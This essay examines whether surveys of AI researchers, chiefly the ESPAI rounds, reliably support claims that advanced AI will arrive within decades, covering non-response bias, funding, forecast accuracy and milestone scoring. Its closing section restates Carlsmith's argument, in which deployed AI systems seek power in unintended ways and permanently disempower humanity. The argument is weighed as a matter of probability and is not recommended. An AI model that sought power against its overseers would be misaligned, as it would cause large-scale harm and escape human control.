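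For the 2023 round, the organisers collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. 1,607 of the addresses didn't work, which left 18,459. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. By that definition 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%. Another 492 opened the survey but answered no questions.

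To raise the response rate, Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to people at 5% of the addresses and nothing to those at another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to opt in or out because of strong views on AI risk. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey dealt with AI risk, because the e-mails named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of public attention.

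About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. People most often skipped the question about when AI could take over the job of an AI researcher. Any serious participation bias must therefore come from who started the survey.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a close comparison. Its organisers also sent a vague invitation to people who had published at top machine learning conferences in 2022, and 6.2% took part. The table also includes the surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier and a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers that Grace and colleagues cite.

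| Survey | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 | 582 | 6% |
| Language-processing researchers, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

Grace and colleagues also cite an analysis of 199 surveys of all kinds. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. By that standard 15% is good, but the results could still be biased, since those of other large surveys may be biased too.

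### What a low response rate does to the result

If r is the response rate, the error that non-response causes in an average is

respondents' average − everyone's average = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

A low response rate does not bias the results if respondents and non-respondents hold the same views on average. If the 2,778 respondents were a random sample of the 18,459 people reached, a percentage based on all their answers would probably be within two percentage points of the figure for the whole group. A low rate becomes a problem when something affects both people's willingness to respond and their opinions.

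In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group from the AGI conferences, which expected advanced AI earliest, had a response rate of 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek AI association. As a result, the AGI group made up 20% of the people approached but 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom attribute such differences in response rate to whether people knew who was asking.

In the worst case, non-response could distort ESPAI's results severely. If 15% of those invited respond and half of them hold some view, the true share of everyone invited who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondent shares the view, to 92.5%, if every non-respondent does. The same limits apply to the combined forecast, because it is an average of probabilities. Among all the researchers invited, the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

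Almost no voluntary survey could pass this test. Even a 60% response rate would leave a range from 30% to 70%. A more useful question is how the result would change if people who hold a view were somewhat more willing to respond.

Imagine 10,000 invited researchers, of whom 2,500 hold a view and 7,500 don't. If 24% of the first group and 12% of the second respond, the survey gets 600 answers from holders and 900 from the rest. The overall response rate is 15%, as in ESPAI, and 40% of respondents hold the view, although only 25% of those invited do. In general, if a share s of respondents hold a view and holders are k times as likely to respond, then

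true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

A twofold difference in willingness to respond can have only a limited effect on the combined forecast. If nobody was more than twice as likely to respond as anybody else, an average of 50% among respondents means an average of between 33% and 67% among everyone invited. The average would be as low as 33% only if half the respondents were certain that HLMI will arrive by 2047, the other half were certain that it won't, and the first half were twice as willing to respond as the second. Real opinions are less extreme, so the distortion would be smaller. Asking for probabilities instead of years probably had a larger effect, since it moved the median chance of HLMI within 20 years from 50% to 30%.

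### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To look for bias, the organisers drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information about them. Grace and colleagues report these differences:

- Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though only about one in ten people in either group was a woman.
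- Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate.
- People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate.

This check can show whether people with a given trait are over- or under-represented in the sample, if the trait is visible on a personal web page. The organisers also tested whether people with these traits gave different dates, and for most of the traits they found no statistically significant link. Some of these comparisons were small. The one for citations split 229 people into four groups and could easily have missed a difference of several years.

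The check can't detect a difference of opinion between people who look alike on paper. Two doctoral students in the same laboratory may have the same number of citations, but one is curious about human-level AI and answers the survey, while the other thinks the subject is silly and deletes the e-mail. Giving more weight to an underrepresented group doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the members who responded think like those who didn't.

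The organisers also asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI might arrive. Only 7.6% answered "a great deal", so people with a special interest in the question did not dominate the survey. Even if all of them had been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower an average probability of 50% only to about 46%. But nobody knows what share of non-respondents would have answered "a great deal", and a milder interest could also make someone more willing to complete a 15-minute questionnaire.

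The only way to learn what non-respondents think is to get answers from some of them. Müller and Bostrom tried this after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part. Dreyfus called their questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and thought any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His refusal was related to his opinion about the date. If many others refused for the same reason, the survey's dates are too early.

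Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal e-mail to reply, and three did. Two expected advanced AI earlier than was typical of their group, and the third expected it later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom rightly say that the sample is too small for a confident judgment, though they found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. Someone as dismissive as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too, so the test was unlikely to capture such views.

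ESPAI's organisers acknowledge this gap. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), Katja Grace asks what the 2016 non-respondents thought and answers, "we don't know". In AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methods, she suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the higher payment brought in reluctant researchers and they forecast later dates, that would be evidence that the usual respondents give earlier dates than researchers as a whole.

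### Industry researchers and researchers from Asia

The organisers found that industry researchers were the most underrepresented group. Some of them work at the companies building the largest models and have seen systems that the public hasn't. If that leads them to expect faster progress, their underrepresentation makes the survey's dates too late. But researchers who spend their days fixing a company's products may better understand what AI can't do, so having too few of them could also make the dates too early. Industry researchers also include people at banks and carmakers who know no more about unreleased models than professors do.

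The organisers didn't report a significant difference in dates between industry and academia, and a moderate difference would have little effect on the average forecast. If industry researchers made up 30% of non-respondents, they would be about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone invited. If they also gave HLMI by 2047 a probability 20 percentage points higher than academics did, weighting them by their share of those invited would raise the average probability by only about two points. This assumes that the industry researchers who responded are typical of those who didn't.

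Respondents who had studied in Asia expected advanced AI 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were less likely to respond, so Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that an unbiased survey would have found earlier dates.

She is probably right about the direction, but the effect is small. Of the 1,609 respondents in the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624 had studied in Asia, or 39%. If such people responded at 84% of the base rate, they were about 46% of those invited. Correcting for this gives them seven more percentage points of weight, and 7% of 11 years is less than one year. (The calculation is rough, partly because the 84% refers to people who are in Asia and the 11 years to people who studied there.)

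The regional gap casts doubt on the idea of a single expert opinion. Grace and colleagues found it in all three rounds, so it isn't limited to one sample. Even if everyone had responded, a survey with a different mix of countries would have produced a different headline date, and the survey doesn't show which region's researchers are better informed.

### The researchers who objected

Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that some of them make respondents assume HLMI will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

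Both complaints are mainly about the questions on AI's impact and on extinction. They matter for the forecast dates only if people who dislike those questions also expect HLMI later than others do. This is quite likely, because someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist has reason to dislike the questions and to give a late date.

Refusals like Dietterich's can have distorted the results only to a limited extent, because only 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. If all of them had put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at zero, including them would lower an average of 50% to about 42%. About 15,000 others never opened the survey, most of them probably for ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, for example, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who e-mail asking her to do more work.

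In 2024 the organisers added a link for people to say why they were declining. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people invited used it, and two of those gave reasons connected with their opinions. One reason was that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve replies are too few to support any estimate of how many non-respondents decline for such reasons. Grace mentions a figure of something like 10%, though she thinks it unlikely to be that high.

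Grace's main reply concerns the extinction questions. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because they feel strongly about it, so committed worriers can't account for the figure. This is a good argument, but people who find the subject absurd may still have stayed away. It also doesn't cover the dates, though someone could make the same comparison for them using the question about how much thought respondents had given to the timing of HLMI.

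### The funders

Other critics point to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers suspect that the funding influenced how the survey asks about extinction.

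Grace told the magazine that the criticism is "probably hard to head off", but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. In the FAQ, she adds that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents. She says it would be odd to pay $100,000 to reduce non-response bias and then feel obliged to the funders to introduce bias.

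This is fairly good evidence against the charge of deliberate distortion, and so is the organisers' habit of publishing the 2116 date for full automation next to the much earlier one for HLMI. They also released the anonymised answers, so anyone can recompute the results. A funder can still influence research by choosing to support people who already find a question important, without asking for a particular result. That might explain why the survey has several questions about extinction, but it is harder to see how it would change the forecast dates.

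The links between funders, organisers and philosophers affect how much the survey adds to other evidence. Müller and Bostrom thank Toby Ord for helping to formulate their questions, and Grace and colleagues thank Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra for help with their research. Carlsmith drew on Open Philanthropy's investigations. When a philosopher from this circle cites a survey that others in it designed, the survey's choice of question is not independent evidence that the question is good. The answers are more independent because they come from thousands of researchers, most of whom have no special interest in the subject.

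### Whether conference authors are the right people to ask

Strictly, S3 is only about the researchers who received an invitation. Even if all 18,459 had responded, the survey would have measured the views of researchers who had recently published at six venues, and there are reasons to want the views of a different group.

Mitchell objects that the organisers left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspects that respondents are mostly junior people, who have fewer e-mails to deal with. Highly cited authors responded at a lower rate, which supports her suspicion, though citations had no significant effect on the dates respondents predicted. Respondents were also fairly new to the work, with a median of five years in their area of AI.

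Company researchers who publish nothing can't receive an invitation, and they include some of the people closest to unreleased systems. Including them might well make the forecast dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate, because people who believe that human-level AI is near have an extra reason to join a company trying to build it. A weaker version of this problem affects the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, and a higher response rate would not change who chooses a career in AI.

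Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. This is reassuring about bias, but it also means that most of the responses came from people who had not studied the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead chose the experts for its panel individually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts as "carefully chosen" and collects forecasts from them every month. Panelists get more practice than people who answer a single questionnaire, but the organisers must judge who counts as an expert. Grace considers it a strength of ESPAI that it replaces such judgments with a rule anyone can check, namely publication at a listed venue.

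The panel also provides some evidence on how much the choice of group matters. In spring 2026, the institute asked superforecasters as well as the experts its question about AGI. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI before 2100 was the same as the experts', and their median date was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The two groups gave almost the same answer despite being chosen in very different ways, although they may have relied on much the same public information about AI.

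## Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Even if every invited researcher had answered and changes in wording had not affected the answers, ESPAI would show only what the field thinks. S4 is the premise that this opinion is a reliable guide to when advanced AI will arrive. Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but ESPAI's organisers have also asked about narrower tasks since 2016, and AI has mastered enough of them to allow a rough test of researchers' forecasts.

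### Building AI and dating it

Researchers who train models know which methods work and what current systems can't do, which helps them forecast the next year. But the date HLMI arrives also depends on factors such as how much money companies will spend, how fast chips will improve and how many ideas are still missing. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI.

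*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is the best-known study of how well experts predict. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. The result may not carry over to AI, since predicting political events differs from predicting technology, but it shows that someone can know a subject deeply and still predict it badly.

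Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, use earlier psychological research to ask when experts can be trusted. Experts do well on tasks that are repeated, can be broken into parts and, above all, give quick feedback, but badly on unique events with little feedback. The first arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, and most people who predict its date never find out how good their judgment was.

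Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from money and hard work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will settle such a problem, though Armstrong and Sotala took the conjecture's age as a hint that a proof was probably not close.

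One set of ESPAI questions draws more on researchers' direct experience. Respondents said which area of AI they had worked in longest and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that covers a quarter of the distance in five years would, at a steady pace, need another fifteen. In 2023, the median projection from these answers was 19 years to human level, fairly close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 forecast for full automation of labor. This is mild evidence that the HLMI answers reflect experience, but an area such as speech recognition could reach human level decades before machines can do everything.

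### Sixty years of published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they labeled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions looked like everyone else's.

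That comparison rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The two had apparently used a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument, and they agree that this was an error. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

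| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but AI researchers outside the AGI field were half as likely as AGI researchers to choose the 10-to-25-year range, so the corrected data don't rule out that expertise affects forecasts. The data also don't show that expertise makes forecasts more accurate, because none of the groups' predicted dates for human-level AI has come true.

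The wide spread of dates remains a problem. AI Impacts accepts that many individual predictions must be wrong, but points out that the combined distribution could still be informative. Averages of many noisy guesses are often accurate, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most of the field shares.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had placed AI about as far ahead as newer predictions did, and they suspected that the newer ones suffered from the same biases. But only short-range predictions could have failed by 2012, because someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2060 was not yet wrong. The database also over-represents people who chose to publish a date. It seems to count the AI researcher Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists as one prediction, although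 most of those scientists apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. The famous early failures may be weak evidence of what ordinary researchers believed at the time.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

A survey avoids this bias towards people with something to announce. The 2016 round of ESPAI included forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, which outsiders can check. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers to the fixed-probabilities wording with his own judgement of which tasks AI had mastered by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so he subtracted a year from the time elapsed and used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the respondents' probabilities implied about 9 mastered tasks, and judged that AI had mastered 10,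 with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

Levermore also computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. He first reported 0.19 and later revised it to 0.21. Readers can reproduce the revised score from his table of answers by assigning each task the highest stated probability whose date had passed, or 10% if no date had passed.

| Probability counted | Tasks | Mastered | Squared error per task | Total |
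|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 if mastered, 0.01 if not | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | | 6.80 |

The respondents' total error of 6.80 across 32 tasks averages 0.21 per task, about 15% lower than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. That is a weak baseline, because most of the tasks had not happened. Giving every task the same 28% chance, the share that had happened (9 of 32), would have scored 0.20, slightly better than the respondents. The respondents had the overall pace about right, but their scores show little skill in telling which tasks would come first.

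Levermore judges the forecasts more favourably. When he shuffled them among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would move fastest. He used only one shuffle, though, and the average over all shuffles of the probabilities in the table is about 0.27. His method is also somewhat unfair to the respondents, because it counts a task with a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten as a flat 10%. His best evidence concerns the pace. The score would have been about 0.26 if respondents had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer.

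Researchers who forecast well over five years may not do so over decades, as Levermore himself warns. A researcher can often name the method that will probably succeed at a task five years away, but the method for a task fifty years away may not exist yet. The 2016 survey included two such long-range tasks, both mathematical. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, within 35 years, and a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 50 years. Levermore couldn't test either forecast in 2023, but events since then have tested both.

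### Six milestones from the 2023 round

The 2023 respondents forecast the same two tasks and several new ones. The table compares six of their forecasts, as Grace and colleagues report them, with events up to late 2026.

| Milestone | 50% chance by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2033 or earlier | Met |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | 2033 or earlier | Probably met |
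| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2033 or earlier | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Open |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Met on a lenient reading |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met |

The last of these shows how much depends on the scoring. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The survey question gives the Millennium Prize problems, which include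 the Riemann hypothesis, as examples.

The question also requires the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That guidance disqualifies the proof if the requirement is read strictly. Under a more lenient reading, which only requires AI to do work that mathematicians had been unable to do, the milestone came 24 years before the survey's 50% date. The survey's definition of "feasible" supports the lenient reading, because the milestone counts if a leading lab could have reached it without the guidance within a year. That seems likely after such a result, though the proof doesn't establish it.

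An earlier case fits the strict wording better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős proposed the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. They checked a finished proof, so their work was not input into finding it. The conjecture was 80 years old, which meets the milestone's requirement of a long-standing problem, although it is less famous than the Riemann hypothesis.

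If the disproof counts, AI met the milestone in May 2026, about 24 years before the survey's 50% date. This is true however strictly one scores the Riemann proof.

The wording matters more for the milestone on publishable theorems, which requires AI to prove them "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with them itself. People had posed both the Riemann hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture, so a strict scorer would leave this milestone open, while a lenient one would count the two results and say that the forecast was 19 years too late.

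The Putnam forecast is easier to check. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and has since solved open problems much harder than those in the Putnam, which have known solutions. The 2016 respondents' median date of 2051 was about a quarter of a century too late, and the 2023 respondents' forecast was too late by several years at most.

In October 2026, the programming language PHP, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that month, in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, that security researchers had found the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. This doesn't strictly meet the milestone, because people ran the audits and the milestone also requires the AI to write the fix, but a leading lab could very likely close that gap within a year.

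Progress on physical work looks slower. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on a production line with 96% success. That is still far from wiring a house after a one-sentence instruction. The 2023 forecasts for laundry and wiring could both still be right. The 2016 forecast for laundry was too early, since its 50% date fell around the start of 2022 and Levermore judged the task unmet a year later. He reached the same verdict on the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had expected AI to win within four years. Perhaps no leading lab tried very hard at it, in which case the forecast may have been right about what was feasible.

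### What the thirteen-year drop shows

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If ChatGPT and its successors were real evidence about how fast AI was advancing, researchers were right to revise their forecasts. The quality of the earlier forecasts depends on whether well-informed people should have been so surprised by these systems.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander gives reasons to doubt AI researchers' forecasts. He compared their 2016 and 2022 survey answers with what had happened by 2023. He found the 2016 respondents remarkably accurate, with six milestones coming earlier than their median dates and six later. The 2022 respondents did much worse. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. They also gave future dates for two milestones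 that AI had reached in 2021. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more that they had placed four to ten years away.

By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, because a milestone can hardly be late within a year of the forecast. A fairer test is how many milestones came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. If the 32 forecasts were well calibrated, about three milestones should ever come that early, but eight already had. ChatGPT accounts for several of the eight, so they were partly one large surprise. But respondents who were years out of date about poker were not closely following the field outside their own specialty.

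Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, such as a few for an easy task and five to ten for a harder one, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half of the six years it would have moved if respondents had always placed it equally far off. If people do answer this way, the good results from 2016 were partly luck. The HLMI date didn't move later, since it was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022.

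There is also evidence that researchers learn from progress in AI. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities answers changed by a statistically significant amount between 2022 and 2023 for 7 of the 32 tasks. Most of these involved language, speech or video, where progress had been most visible. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved about six years closer, while the forecasts for folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets hardly changed. If researchers had merely been excited about AI, they would probably have predicted earlier dates for every task.

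But the respondents brought the dates forward only where they had already seen progress. Their forecast for publishable theorems didn't change between the two rounds, and the change for the Putnam competition was too small to distinguish from chance. Within three years, AI's most striking successes were in mathematics. The 13-year drop is therefore good evidence that researchers react to events, but not that they anticipate them. They could revise the 2047 date in a similar way after the next surprise.

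### Whether other forecasters do better

If researchers lack skill in forecasting, people selected for that skill might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022 and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

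- it reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- it answers questions well across many fields
- it solves programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- it learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

Rose Hadshar and the institute report a median date of 2060 among superforecasters, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Only about two dozen experts answered this question, and the nine who specialised in AI also had a median of 2046. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT's release.

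By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. On AI, both groups had expected too little. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

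| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This supports S4 a little, because it suggests that knowing about AI helps people forecast it. But four related questions are weak evidence, and even the experts gave these outcomes a probability of only 24.6%. The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated how much cheaper green hydrogen would become and how fast carbon capture would grow.

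As in Tetlock's study, individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that extrapolated existing trends. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views about risks by 2100, so their three-year records can't settle the long-range disagreement.

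The monthly forecasts of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may eventually provide a better record, but one of its first questions drew strong criticism. Respondents chose which of three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, would best match reality. In the slow scenario, AI could complete half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher. A critic objected that even this was too ambitious and that there was no option for anyone who expected less. A co-author of the report replied that the slow scenario was still the best match for such a person, and that some people thought AI had already reached it.

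A year later, one part of the slow scenario looks too cautious. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs, which is no longer true of mathematics. The critic may still be right about the dishwasher.

The institute accepted a second objection and corrected its wording. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expected 30% of the panel to pick a scenario would enter 30% whether they were almost sure of that share or barely more confident than not. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how likely the panel thought rapid progress was.

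### Which way the errors run

Since 2016, researchers' largest errors have been forecasts that were too late. The arrival premise needs only a lower limit on the probability of advanced AI, so inaccurate forecasts can still support it if they tend to be too late. An advocate of the argument from surveys could therefore replace S4 with a weaker premise, that researchers don't put the date much too early.

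The record gives this weaker premise some support, but less than the size of the errors suggests. By 2026, events could already have shown that a forecast for 2045 was too late, but no one can show that it was too early until 2045 has passed. Any list of surprises drawn up soon after a survey will therefore lean towards forecasts that were too late. By 2023, enough time had passed to see both kinds of error in the 2016 forecasts, and Alexander found equal numbers of each. The forecasts that were too late also share a cause, the unexpected success of large language models and the systems developed from them, so they are closer to one large error than to many independent ones.

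Forecasts for writing, coding and mathematics have tended to be too late, while some for games and robotics were too early. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, so slow progress in robotics could delay it past 2047 even if AI masters mathematics quickly. Powerful AI, as Dung defines it, could arrive much sooner because it doesn't need to do physical work. This pattern of errors therefore strengthens the case for an arrival premise about powerful AI more than for one about HLMI.

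Anyone who moves the survey dates earlier because AI has done things researchers thought were decades away is no longer simply deferring to researchers. Those achievements are direct evidence about AI progress, available to someone who has never read a survey.

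## How strong an arrival premise the surveys can support

A survey can show that researchers take the arrival of advanced AI by 2100 seriously without showing that they think it likely. S5 is the assumption that the researchers' probability is as high as the arrival premise requires. Philosophers word that premise more or less strongly, and the stronger versions require a higher probability, so S5 can be false even if every number in the survey is sound.

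### Four strengths of the premise

A philosopher might claim any of four things about the arrival of advanced AI by a given deadline:

- nobody can rule it out
- it has at least a 10% chance
- it is more likely than not
- it will happen

The claim that nobody can rule out advanced AI within decades means only that its probability is clearly above zero. This is hard to deny, but it supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible. A 10% chance is worth planning for if the harm would be great enough, and that is all Bales and colleagues need, since they argue only for plausibility. Carlsmith claims that arrival by 2070 is more likely than not. Dung's first premise, read literally, is an unqualified statement about what humanity will be able to build by 2100. No probability short of 100% proves such a statement, but most people would be willing to assert it if they thought it was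 around 95% likely.

The table compares the 2023 forecasts for three deadlines. Adamczewski gives the years each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The table's values are estimates interpolated between those points and could be off by a few percentage points.

| 2023 forecast | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 52% | 62% | 77% |
| FAOL, mean | 19% | 30% | 45% |
| Both pooled, median | 22% | 47% | 77% |

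All nine values are well above 10%, so the combined forecasts support the two weaker claims for every deadline. They support the claim that arrival is more likely than not for HLMI at all three deadlines, for the pooled forecast only by 2100, and for full automation of labor at none.

The HLMI figure for 2050 is just above half and is conditional on science continuing undisrupted. A 5% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI would lower it to about 49%. The figure for 2100, 77% among respondents, is more robust. If people certain that HLMI would arrive by then had been twice as likely to respond as people certain that it would not, the figure for everyone invited would still be about 63%.

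None of the forecasts supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive, because even the highest figures for 2100 leave nearly a one in four chance that it won't have arrived by then. A later deadline would help little with full automation, since the forecast for it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Most respondents, not just a few enthusiasts, gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within decades. Among those who received the fixed-years wording, about 85% gave it a chance of 10% or more within 40 years. Among those who received the fixed-probabilities wording, about 85% thought it would be 10% likely within 20 years.

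For full automation, the arrival premise does depend on a minority of respondents. With the fixed-years wording, the median probability of full automation within 50 years was exactly 10%, and at least 15% of respondents answered 0%. The mean was about 25% because some people gave much higher answers.

### Survey figures in a full argument

Carlsmith encourages readers who disagree with his forecast to substitute their own numbers. He gives these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

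1. Building the relevant AI systems is possible and affordable by 2070: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
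6. That is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The last five multiply to about 0.079, so the result is 7.9% of whatever probability the reader gives to arrival.

| Arrival figure | Chance of arrival by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% |
| HLMI, mean | 62% | 4.9% |
| Both pooled, median | 47% | 3.7% |
| FAOL, mean | 30% | 2.4% |
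| Certain arrival | 100% | 7.9% |

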